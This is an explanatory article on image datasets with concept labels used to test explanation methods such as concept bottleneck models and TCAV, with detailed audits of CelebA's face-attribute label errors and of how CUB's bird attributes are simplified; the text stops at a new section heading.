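# Image datasets with concept labels for testing explanation methods: faces, birds, medical images and synthetic shapes

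## What concept-labelled images are and how they test an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as the species of a bird or the grade of arthritis in a knee. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which turn pixels into a label through many layers of arithmetic. The layers contain numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them, so researchers in explainable AI have developed methods that describe a classifier in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of an image that people can name, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". Checking such a description requires images already labelled with the concepts they show. In a concept-labelled dataset, these labels come from people or from the program that drew the images.

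Every entry in such a dataset has three parts, usually written (x, c, y). The image x is a grid of pixel values, c is a list of concept labels, and y is the task label, which the classifier has to predict. For example, if the dataset has just three concepts, black plumage, black beak and large body, then a photograph of a raven has c = (1, 1, 1) and y is "raven". A crow is also black with a black beak, but it is smaller, so a photograph of a crow has c = (1, 1, 0). Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use the same two birds to show how changing one concept, size, can change the right answer.

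### Two families of method that need the labels

One family of explanation methods builds the concepts into the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as two functions applied in sequence. The first, g, takes the image x and outputs one score per concept. The second, f, takes only those scores and outputs the task label, so the prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)).

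Suppose that for the raven photograph g outputs 0.95 for black plumage, 0.90 for black beak and 0.10 for large body, and that f adds up two totals:

- raven = plumage + beak + 2 × large body
- crow = plumage + beak + 1

The raven total is 2.05 and the crow total 2.85, so the model answers "crow". This is wrong, and the concept scores show that the error comes from the bird's size, which the model scored at only 0.10. If a person who can see that the bird is large changes that score to 1, the raven total rises to 3.85 and the answer becomes "raven". Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

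Koh and colleagues turned an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values. They trained the two halves, g and f, in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, g learns first and f then learns from g's imperfect outputs. In the joint version, both learn together by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error, where the researcher chooses λ. A small λ lets the concept scores differ from the labels when that reduces the task error.

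Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a variant called the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. For each concept, the network computes one vector for "present" (ĉ⁺), one for "absent" (ĉ⁻), and a probability p that the concept is present, then passes on the mixture p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻. With p = 0.10 for large body, the mixture for the raven photograph is 90% "absent" vector and 10% "present" vector. A correction sets p to 1, which leaves only the "present" vector. The design suits datasets whose concept list omits something the task needs, because a vector can carry more information than whether the concept is present, but this also makes it harder to tell what f is using.

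The other family of methods starts from a network already trained without any concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a concept inside such a network. To find "black beak" in a bird classifier, a tester gathers one set of photographs that show a black beak and another set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations (the numbers) at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the black-beak side.

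Finding the direction does not yet show that the classifier's answers depend on it. For that, Kim and colleagues take a photograph x from the class of interest, here ravens, and calculate whether the raven score would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer, h for the remaining part of the network up to the raven score, and v for the CAV scaled to length one. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarises this over the whole class:

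TCAV score = (number of raven images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of raven images)

If the raven score rises for 80 of 100 raven photographs, the TCAV score for "black beak" is 0.8. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. Even two sets of random pictures will produce a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

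The two families need very different data. The original CBM needs a value for every concept on every training image. A CAV needs only two sets of images per concept, and these need not come from the classifier's own training data. Kim and colleagues took theirs from other labelled datasets and from an image search engine, using as few as 30 pictures in some experiments. Images used this way form a probe dataset. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) describes one hybrid, the post-hoc CBM, in which CAVs fitted on roughly a hundred images each replace g, and only the last step from concepts to classes needs training.

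### What the labels make it possible to measure

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) names three quantities that researchers commonly use to judge these models: how often the task predictions are right, how often the concept predictions are right, and whether supplying the true concepts improves the task predictions. Measuring the first requires only the task labels y, while measuring either of the others requires the concept labels c.

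Concept accuracy is the simplest measure to compute. On the raven photograph, with 0.5 as the cut-off for "present", the model gets two of the three concepts right. Researchers can compare the two families by calculating the same figure for a linear classifier fitted inside an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues did this on CUB, a set of bird photographs. Their bottleneck models got about 3% of the concept labels wrong, and linear probes on a standard network got about 9% wrong. This favours the CBM where somebody already knows which concepts matter, but the difference is to be expected because the CBM was trained on the labels.

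Corrections test whether f uses the concepts sensibly. The tester replaces predicted values with recorded ones and measures how the task error changes. On knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues found that supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a second kind of intervention, in which a person edits the picture so that the concept appears or disappears. Editing the picture tests g as well as f. Both results are hard to interpret with a CAV because, as Koh and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to shift a network's activations to change one concept without changing the others.

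Labels can also reveal when an explanation includes the wrong concepts. Aysel and colleagues rank the concepts by how much each contributed to a prediction, then check the labels to see whether the top-ranked ones are present in that image. For post-hoc CBMs on CUB, they were often absent.

If the dataset records the position of each concept, a tester can also check whether a concept score is grounded, meaning that it depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. Hiding the raven's beak should lower a grounded "black beak" score, but hiding a patch of wing of the same size should not. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a target region with a control region in this way because painting over any part of a picture disturbs a network to some extent.

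### Why accurate concepts do not prove an explanation right

A model can get every concept label right on every raven photograph without ever using the beak. As *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains, the clearest case is when all images of a species share one list of concept labels. A network that recognises ravens by their shaggy throat feathers can then output the raven list, (1, 1, 1). Its concept accuracy is 100%, but "black beak" in its explanation only restates that the bird is a raven.

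Shared labels are not the only cause. Yan and colleagues show a CEM that correctly reports the inner side of a lampshade while its strongest evidence lies on the lamp's stem, and that correctly reports a cat's leg while its evidence lies in the background. Lampshades and stems appear together, so a label that covers the whole image does not train the network to use one rather than the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) reports that concept predictors can rely on features outside a concept's region even in datasets built without such shortcuts, so clean data alone does not solve the problem.

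Grounding concerns the evidence that goes into a concept score. Leakage is a separate failure, in which the concept scores carry information about the task label beyond what the concepts themselves express. In the example of the two birds, suppose g gives "black beak" a score of 0.99 for every raven and 0.91 for every crow. Both scores mean "present" and both labels are 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. Yet f can separate the species by the exact beak score and ignore body size. The explanation "black beak present, therefore raven" would then not show a user how the model reached its answer.

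Espinosa Zarlenga expresses this using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the model's output for a concept, C is the recorded label and Y is the task label. In a collection of half ravens and half crows, the beak label is always 1, so it carries zero bits of information about the species, while the leaky beak score carries one bit. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the output for one concept holds more information about another concept than the first concept's label does.

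Papers define leakage differently, and the difference matters for choosing data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it as any information about the target that the concept labels do not contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) defines it as information that helps the prediction but does not fit the concept's meaning. Suppose ravens' beaks are slightly blacker than crows', but the label records only whether a beak is black. A concept score that tracks the shade leaks under the first definition, because the label does not record shade, but not under the second, because shade is part of beak colour. Measuring leakage against coarse labels can therefore count real detail about a concept as leakage because the annotator did not record it.

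Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. The usual view is that it defeats the purpose of the bottleneck, but Espinosa Zarlenga objects that concept lists in practice are nearly always incomplete. If "large body" is removed from the raven example, the two species have identical labels, and a model that leaks nothing can only guess between them. On this argument, some leakage is benign, as long as the model still responds properly when a person supplies the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues agree in principle, but hold that nobody can call leakage benign without knowing where the extra information comes from. That seems right, and finding the source depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

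Leakage and poor grounding also undermine corrections. If the "black beak" score reflects how raven-like the bird is overall, f has learned to use it that way, and a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak gives f a number with a different meaning. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on the knee X-rays. When they trained a joint model with a very small λ, which prioritised fitting the arthritis grade, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. In another trial, they replaced f with a simpler linear function. Task and concept accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. Requiring high concept accuracy is therefore reasonable, but two models with the same concept accuracy can behave quite differently once someone acts on their explanations.

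CAV tests are also limited to concepts that somebody thought to collect pictures of. If the network relies on throat feathers and no one has labelled them, TCAV will return scores for beak and plumage but not for throat feathers. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise this objection to all methods with a fixed concept list. They study methods that discover concepts without labels and find that many of those explanations do not reproduce the model's outputs well either.

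### Kinds of concept label

How much of this a dataset can reveal depends on what its makers recorded, and most of all on whether they labelled each image separately (instance-level labels) or gave every image of a class the same labels (class-level labels). If "large body" is a class-level label for ravens, it applies even to a close-up of a raven's head. Class-level labels take less work to collect and avoid mistakes on single images, but y then fully determines c, so the lookup trick works. Koh and colleagues' original paper uses one dataset of each kind. Radiologists graded each knee X-ray, whereas the bird labels are class-level, set by a majority vote over each species.

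Labels also differ in scale. A binary label records whether a concept is present, an ordinal label records a grade, such as how narrow a knee joint has become, and a continuous label records a measurement. Datasets with binary labels often split one property into several entries. CUB lists "red wing" and "black wing" separately, so Koh and colleagues corrected all the wing colours at once, assuming that a person who looks at a wing would name its colour. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for graded concepts because it treats an error of one grade the same as an error of three.

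Most labels apply to the whole image, but some datasets also mark where the concept appears, using a pixel mask (an outline of the exact area that shows the concept), a bounding box, or a single point on the relevant part. Yan and colleagues found six image datasets with some kind of position data, including CUB and the face dataset CelebA, and also used two without any, one of flowers and one of food. Masks suit concepts like "black beak" better than "large body", because judging size requires seeing the whole bird and probably something next to it for scale.

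The survey *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists the kinds of concept that researchers have labelled: properties of a whole scene such as rain, whole objects, parts of objects, and attributes of objects such as material, texture and colour. Only some of these have an obvious location in the image.

The last difference is whether the labels distinguish an absent concept from an unknown one. If a raven's head is behind a branch and the dataset offers only 0 and 1, the annotator has to guess or write "absent", and a test will then count a sensible prediction as an error. CUB's original annotations include a "not visible" option, and Koh and colleagues used it to avoid corrections that no human looking at the photograph could have made. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, a finding can similarly be "not mentioned", which is different from being absent.

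### Which datasets researchers use

Schwalbe's survey of the field as of 2022 covers more than fifteen image datasets in three groups. The large, diverse sets contain everyday photographs. BRODEN, for example, merges several older collections into 63,305 images with 1,197 labelled classes, from colours to whole scenes, though some of those classes have only ten examples. Schwalbe recommends such sets for testing large networks under practical conditions. Domain-specific sets cover one subject in detail, such as faces (CelebA), birds (CUB) or knees. The simple sets contain little besides shapes, colours or textures and suit first trials of a method. They include dSprites, with 737,280 computer-drawn images, and 3dshapes, with 480,000. Both contain every value of every concept equally often. Among the photograph collections in the survey's table, only the small sets for colours and materials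 come close to this balance.

Skirzyński and colleagues have since counted the datasets that appear in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published from 2020 onwards, and recorded four kinds of problem with the labels. Labels are "noisy" when annotators made errors or were unsure, "missing" when some values were not recorded, and "subjective" when people may reasonably disagree about the concept. They have "no clear use" when correcting a concept would serve no practical purpose, as when the task is to predict whether a face is attractive from the person's other facial features.

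| Dataset | Images of | Images | Concepts | Papers | Problems with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | birds | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 | animals | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | noisy, missing, no clear use |
| CelebA | faces | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | skin lesions | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | skin lesions | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | subjective |
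| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI | knee X-rays | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | missing; noise not checkable |

CUB appears in 59% of the papers, more than three times as often as any other set. It is also the only image set in the table with all four problems. None of Schwalbe's simple sets is among the ten most used. The count excludes papers that only use CAVs, so it probably understates how often testers use broad collections such as BRODEN, which can provide probe images for many concepts.

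The work of labelling explains much of this concentration. Each concept needs a separate judgement for every image, which comes to nearly 3.7 million judgements for CUB's 312 attributes, so researchers reuse existing datasets. Most of these were made for other purposes. As Skirzyński and colleagues note, researchers who reuse them often don't know how many labels are wrong, whether every concept matters for the task, or whether the list leaves out something the task needs. When a model does badly on one of these datasets, the fault may lie in the model or in the labels, and it is often impossible to tell which from the dataset alone. Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate images of cartoon robots and Sudoku boards, and set the rule linking concepts to task labels themselves.

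## Face photographs: CelebA and its attribute labels

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong collected the photographs from the web and released the set in 2015. Each photograph has 40 binary concept labels, usually called attributes, and the positions of five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Some attributes name objects, such as eyeglasses or a necktie, and others describe the hair, skin or face shape. The attributes also include "blurry", which describes the photograph itself, and "attractive", which is a matter of opinion.

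CelebA labels each photograph separately, so two pictures of the same actor can differ in "smiling" or "wearing hat". It has no separate task label, so whoever runs a test has to choose one, usually by using some of the 40 attributes as the prediction target.

CelebA's creators published almost nothing about how the images were labeled. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) quotes the only description, a single sentence attributing the labels to "a professional labeling company". Nobody outside the project knows what instructions the annotators had, how many judged each photograph, or whether they saw the whole picture or only the face.

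### Other collections of faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is older and smaller than CelebA, with about 13,200 photographs of 5,700 people and 74 attributes. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues explain in *MAAD-Face* (2020) that these attributes are a classifier's scores, positive for "present" and negative for "absent", so a test against them compares one classifier with another. Three people who checked a sample agreed with 72% of the labels and found the label "attractive man" mostly on women's faces. LFWA, also called LFWA+, labels the LFW photographs with CelebA's 40 attributes. Testers can use it to try the same concepts on a second set of pictures, but the company that labeled CelebA also assigned these labels, and their origin is just as undocumented.

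CelebAMask-HQ contains 30,000 of the CelebA photographs at higher resolution, with a mask for every visible part of the face, such as the hair, nose or upper lip. The masks make it possible to test whether a concept score depends on the right region. FASSEG is a much smaller set that labels each pixel as eyes, nose, mouth, hair, skin or background. Testers use it with Picasso, a set of altered faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth are either in their usual places or swapped. The task is to tell the normal faces from the scrambled ones. Both kinds contain the same parts, so a list of the concepts present isn't enough to tell them apart, and a correct explanation has to include how the parts are arranged.

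### Two annotators, 1,000 photographs

Wu and colleagues first tested whether people agree on CelebA's attributes. Two annotators separately judged all 40 attributes on the same 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, seeing only the cropped face. They agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for just 12 attributes.

The annotators disagreed least about eyeglasses, with 3 disagreements, all over glasses pushed up onto the head. "Wearing hat" had 14, mostly over scarves and visors. They disagreed most about high cheekbones (512 photographs), pointy nose (490) and oval face (466). Two people labelling by coin toss would disagree on about 500. For half of the 40 attributes, the annotators disagreed on 150 or more photographs.

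Wu and colleagues blame loose definitions, and a written rule would surely settle the scarves. It is less obvious that one could settle cheekbones.

The 95% threshold is also easier to reach for rare attributes. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of concept directions like the CAV, reports that about 4% of CelebA's training images are labeled as having a mustache. Two people who independently gave that label to a random 4% of faces would agree on about 92% of all faces. The annotators' 97.8% agreement on mustaches is higher, but it is weaker evidence of consistent labeling than their 98.3% on "mouth slightly open", where guessing would give about 50%.

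### The same photograph, labelled twice

Wu and colleagues then compared the released labels of duplicate photographs. Collections taken from the web often contain the same picture more than once, with different brightness or other edits. The team used a face-recognition network to find very similar pairs within each person's photographs, then discarded by hand those that were merely alike, such as two shots taken moments apart, which left 5,068 pairs. If the labelling were consistent, both copies in a pair would have the same 40 values.

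A plain count of conflicts would flatter rare attributes, so the audit divides it by the number that random labelling would produce:

inconsistency = D ÷ (2p(1 − p) × 5,068)

D is the number of pairs whose labels conflict, and p is the share of these photographs labelled "present". The term 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two random labels conflict. A result of 0 means no conflicts, and 1 means as many as expected by chance. For pointy nose, p is 0.276, so chance predicts about 2,026 conflicts. The audit found 860, which gives a result of 0.425.

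Only "blurry" scored worse, at 0.529, though two copies of a picture can actually differ in blur. "Male" and "wearing hat" each conflicted on 12 pairs, but hats are rare, so the inconsistency is 0.045 for "wearing hat" and 0.005 for "male". Fourteen attributes scored above 0.2 and twelve scored below 0.1.

Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, reported that CelebA's labels change between different photographs of one person. Their comparison can't separate labeling mistakes from real changes, since people dye their hair and turn their heads. Comparing the labels on duplicate copies of a photograph removes most of that doubt, because the person looks the same in each copy.

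For the vaguer attributes, the released labels are far more consistent across duplicate photographs than the two new annotators were with each other. The labels for high cheekbones conflicted on 6.8% of the duplicate pairs, while the annotators disagreed on 51.2% of their photographs. For arched eyebrows the figures are 8.5% and 40.6%, and for "attractive" 9.5% and 37.7%. The company's staff may have followed a rule that outsiders don't know, or one person may have labelled all the pictures of each celebrity. Either would make the labels repeatable even if other viewers wouldn't agree with them.

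Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of 0.683 between "high cheekbones" and "smiling" across the whole dataset. Each attribute is present about half the time, so a correlation of that size means the two labels match in roughly 84% of photographs. The annotators may have been marking cheeks lifted by a smile. If so, a model can score well on "high cheekbones" largely by detecting smiles, and a user who takes the score to mean bone structure will misread the explanation.

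### Errors among "present" and "absent" labels

Consistency does not show which label is right. For each of the 12 attributes that people can agree on, Wu and colleagues drew at least 500 photographs labelled in CelebA as having the attribute and at least 500 labelled as lacking it. Two people labelled the photographs again, reconsidered conflicts until they agreed, and compared their labels with CelebA's.

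| Attribute | Wrong among "absent" labels | Wrong among "present" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 1.0% | 57.4% |
| Wearing necklace | 5.4% | 55.8% |
| Bald | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| Wearing necktie | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| Gray hair | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Wearing earrings | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| Mustache | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Wearing hat | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Male | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 20.9% | 1.6% |
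| No beard | 39.2% | 1.2% |

The errors are concentrated among photographs labelled "bald", which overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Only about 3% of the photographs in the duplicate pairs carry that label, so fewer than 2% of all the "bald" values are wrong. But of 100 photographs collected as examples of baldness to fit a CAV, about 43 would show people who are not bald by the auditors' standard. A test that corrects a model's "bald" score to the recorded "present" would also often introduce an error.

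"No beard" has the same problem in reverse, because "absent" there means that the person has a beard. Wu and colleagues attribute the facial-hair errors to short hair, which one person may see as stubble and another as a beard. They suspect that the errors for necklaces, neckties and earrings arose because the company labelled whole photographs, whereas the auditors counted only what was visible in cropped faces. This is a defect for a network that also receives the crop, because when the necklace is cropped out, the network can match a "necklace" label only by using something else that tends to accompany necklaces.

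Most of the errors for "Mouth slightly open" are among the "absent" labels. The audit's abstract reverses the two error rates, but Wu and colleagues' later corrections support the order shown here.

They relabelled this one attribute for the whole dataset. After cleaning the test set by hand, they trained several classifiers on random subsets of the clean labels and grouped the remaining photographs by how much the classifiers agreed. They spot-checked the groups with high agreement and accepted those with under 5% errors, labelled small groups with low agreement by hand, and sent the rest through another round. People checked 60,858 photographs, or 30% of the total. The team defined an open mouth in writing (a glass or cigarette between the lips counts as open), dropped 166 unusable images, and marked 797 as "information not visible", for example because a microphone covers the mouth. The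 share of photographs labelled as showing an open mouth rose from 48.3% to 63.4%.

Four kinds of network trained on the released mouth labels reached about 94% accuracy on the released test labels, but only about 85% on the cleaned ones. By the audit's rates, nearly 12% of the released labels are wrong, so a network that labelled every mouth correctly would match only about 88% of them. A network that matches 94% has learned to reproduce many of the errors, which it could not do if they were random. Networks trained on the cleaned labels reached just over 95% on the cleaned test labels, but only about 86% on the released ones. A tester using CelebA as distributed would therefore rank them below the networks trained on the released labels, even though they are more accurate.

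Heat maps for one of the four networks are consistent with this result. Averaged over the test set, they concentrated on the mouth when the network was trained on clean labels, but showed no visible focus there when it was trained on the released labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reused the cleaned labels and found that the errors are associated with three other attributes: smiling, blurry and high cheekbones. Treating those three as sources of label bias achieved part of the improvement that came from clean training labels, without relabelling the training images.

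### A second estimate

Terhörst and colleagues put the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%. For each attribute, three people judged 50 photographs labelled "present" and 50 labelled "absent". Most of CelebA's eight million labels are "absent", and those tend to be correct more often, so the accuracy across all labels is probably higher than 85%.

The two audits agree on some attributes and disagree on others. Terhörst and colleagues found 32% of "bald" labels and 28% of "necktie" labels wrong, close to the 43% and 30% above, but they found only 6% of goatee labels wrong where Wu and colleagues found 57%. For "mouth slightly open", they found somewhat more errors among the "present" labels than among the "absent" ones. Samples of 50 are small, and Terhörst and colleagues ask readers to treat the figures as indicators, but chance can't explain the gap between 6% and 57%. The two teams probably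 had different ideas of what a goatee is. For the 12 attributes that both measured, the Wu audit deserves more weight because it used ten times as many photographs and resolved its conflicts. It gives no error rates for the other 28. Among those, the three evaluators matched 88% of the "high cheekbones" labels but only 62% of the "oval face" labels. The "high cheekbones" result fits the idea that the company followed some consistent rule.

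Terhörst and colleagues made this check while building MAAD-Face, a much larger set. They trained classifiers on CelebA and LFW and used them to label 3.3 million photographs of about 9,100 people with 47 attributes, leaving about a fifth of the values undefined because the classifier's confidence was low. The evaluators agreed with 91% of the labels they checked. They agreed with every "attractive" label they checked, compared with 81% in CelebA, from which the classifier had learned that attribute. These figures may overstate the quality of the labels, because low-confidence cases had already been excluded and the evaluators saw faces that were easy to classify. A concept model trained on MAAD-Face also learns from another model's predictions rather than from human judgement.

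### Eight attributes, 256 classes

The best-known way to turn CelebA into a test for concept models comes from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. They take the eight attributes whose share of "present" labels is closest to 50% and write them as a string of eight zeros and ones. Each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible strings is a class, and the model predicts the class from the photograph. Six of the eight attributes serve as concepts. The other two are hidden, so the concepts alone don't determine the class. To save computing time, they keep every twelfth photograph, about 16,900 in total, and shrink each to 64 × 64 pixels.

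They define the eight by this rule but don't list them. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) ranks all 40 attributes by how far the share of photographs with each one is from 50%, and its first eight match the balanced concepts in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025). CelebAMask-HQ is a different selection of photographs with slightly different shares. In that set, arched eyebrows replaces wavy hair among the eight, as in Yan and colleagues' version of the task.

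The results of the Wu audit for these attributes are not encouraging:

| Attribute | Annotators' disagreements (of 1,000) | Conflicting duplicates (of 5,068) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 | 0.063 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
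| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 | 0.103 |
| Wavy hair (full CelebA) | 299 | 441 | 0.194 |
| Arched eyebrows (CelebAMask-HQ) | 406 | 430 | 0.191 |

People can agree on only 12 of CelebA's 40 attributes. Of the attributes discussed here, only "mouth slightly open" and "male" are among those 12, and a fifth of the "absent" labels for "mouth slightly open" are wrong. People agree least on "high cheekbones", while "arched eyebrows" has the fourth-lowest agreement and "attractive" the sixth-lowest.

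The errors also accumulate, because changing one attribute puts a photograph in a different class. If conflicts on the eight attributes of full CelebA were independent, about a third of the duplicate pairs would have two different task labels for the same picture, and the two new annotators would choose the same class for only about one photograph in eight. The attributes are not independent, so agreement is probably somewhat higher, but low accuracy on this task is still weak evidence by itself that a model is poor. Yan and colleagues' model got 41% on their version of the task, compared with 86% on the 200 bird species of CUB.

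These labels were included because attributes were chosen for balance. Balance matters because a model can score 97% on "bald" by always predicting "absent". But the CelebA attributes that people easily agree on, such as glasses, hats and neckties, are mostly rare, while those present in about half the images are mostly matters of degree or taste. Of the 12 well-agreed attributes, only "male" and "mouth slightly open" are anywhere near 50%.

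The task is still somewhat useful because the released labels are repeatable enough for a network to learn, and two models given the same flawed labels can be compared on how well they reproduce them or respond to corrections. Replacing the "mouth slightly open" labels with the corrected ones would improve the task with little effort.

Choosing attributes by hand doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses ten, including "attractive", "high cheekbones" and "oval face", and adds a made-up label for whether a person should be hired. To be labelled as hireable, a person must have a pointy nose, the attribute with the second most disagreements in the audit.

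### "Attractive" and "male"

The label "attractive" has no correct value for an audit to recover. Park and He treat it as a record of the annotators' taste and study what it correlates with. They sorted the attributes into groups that tend to occur together and assigned each photograph to the group it matched best. Among faces in the group built around youth, makeup and smiling, their statistical model estimates that women have a 75% chance of being labeled "attractive" and men 28%. In the group built around age, facial hair and body size, the chances are 6% for women and 10% for men. The drop between the two groups is much steeper for women than for men, though the 6% is a rough figure because few women fall into the second group.

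A single concept score for "attractive" therefore means different things on different faces. A classifier given only the other 39 attributes, without the photograph, also predicted the label correctly for 79% of the test images. A concept model could likewise infer "attractive" internally from lipstick and youth.

"Male" is the most repeatable label in the set, and it sometimes serves as the task label. In *SwordBench*, the classifier predicts "male" and the other 39 attributes are the concepts. Although repeatable, the label doesn't necessarily record a person's gender. Park and He point out that annotators sorted the faces into two categories by appearance, and that CelebA has no information about how the people describe themselves. Explaining a "male" prediction in terms of beards and lipstick therefore describes how annotators read faces. The concepts also overlap heavily with the "male"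 label. Of the training images labelled "mustache", 99.96% are also labelled "male", so a direction fitted for mustaches may be a direction for maleness.

The "male" label is easier to justify in tests for bias, where how annotators perceived the person is a reasonable thing to measure. *Attention IoU* (2025) describes the common version of these tests, in which the network predicts blond hair and the tester checks whether its answer depends on "male".

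### Newer labels and limits on use

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have relabelled all 40 attributes, and the corrected "mouth slightly open" values remain the main repair. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) describes a way to find other possible errors by scoring the quality of each label and flagging the lowest-scoring ones for a person to review. In CelebA, the method found many inconsistent labels for hats, beards and eyeglasses, even though these are among the attributes people agree on most.

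CelebA-Dialog replaces yes-or-no values with grades. According to *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), each photograph has a caption and a rating from 0 to 5 for bangs, eyeglasses, beard, smile and age. Grades suit a beard or a smile better than a forced choice, and a tester could use them to check whether a concept score rises with the strength of the concept. But they cover only these five properties and leave out disputed ones such as cheekbones and nose shape. The set also has no direct gender label, so *Freeze and Reveal* takes gender from the pronouns in the captions.

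CelebA's licence allows only non-commercial research, so a university group can use the dataset to compare explanation methods, but a company can't use it to validate a product. Yan and colleagues use the face masks under the same kind of licence, and they don't redistribute images or release a face-attribute model for deployment.

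## Bird photographs: how CUB's labels are made and simplified

CUB-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 60 for most species. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Caltech released it in 2011 to test whether computers could tell similar species apart. Wah, Branson and colleagues took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for photographs, and asked several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check each one (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Their program named the right species for 10.3% of the uncropped test photographs.

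Each photograph comes with a bounding box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 binary attributes in 28 groups. The group "belly colour", for example, has 15 attributes, one for each colour. Wah and colleagues based the list of attributes on an online tool for identifying birds. Every attribute is visual, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, so CUB has no subjective attribute like CelebA's "attractive".

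### One worker's answers

Five workers marked each body part, and the dataset records the median of the positions they marked. For the attributes, it has only one worker's answers per photograph. That worker answered 28 questions, one for each group of attributes, so CUB's nearly 3.7 million attribute values come from about 330,000 answers. According to the README file, also titled *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, each entry records whether the attribute is present, how certain the worker was, and how many seconds the answer took. Certainty has four levels, from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite).

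Wah and colleagues warned from the start that attributes are more open to error and opinion than species names. The workers were not bird experts, and many of the options are similar. Koh and colleagues mention species whose bellies some workers might call red and others rufous, a reddish brown. Because each colour is a separate binary attribute, these answers conflict on both "red belly" and "rufous belly", even if the workers saw the same colour.

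### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Most papers on concept bottleneck models do not use these labels directly. They use a simplified version that Koh and colleagues prepared in 2020, in three steps:

1. For each species and each attribute, take a majority vote. If workers marked the attribute as present in more than half of the species' photographs, the species gets the value 1, and otherwise 0.
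2. Keep only the attributes that have the value 1 in at least 10 of the 200 species. This leaves 112 of the 312.
3. Give every photograph of a species the same list of 112 values.

Suppose an invented species, the marsh crow, has 60 photographs, and workers marked "black wing" in 35 of them (58%). The majority vote then sets "black wing" to 1 for all 60, which changes 25 answers. In 7 of those 25 photographs, the wings are plainly black and the workers made a mistake. Another 10 photographs hide the wings, and the last 8 show young birds with brown wings. The vote therefore corrects 7 labels, but it also assigns black wings to 8 brown-winged birds and 10 birds whose wings are hidden.

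If workers had marked a black wing in only 30 of the 60 photographs, all 60 would have the value 0, because 30 is not more than half. The workers' 30 black-wing labels would be lost.

The second step filters attributes across species. If the vote assigned "black wing" to only nine species, the filter would remove it from the whole dataset, including for marsh crows. Koh and colleagues removed such attributes because they were too sparse. However, an attribute found in only three species narrows the answer down to those three, so the filter discards some of the most distinctive information in the set.

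### The 2020 results

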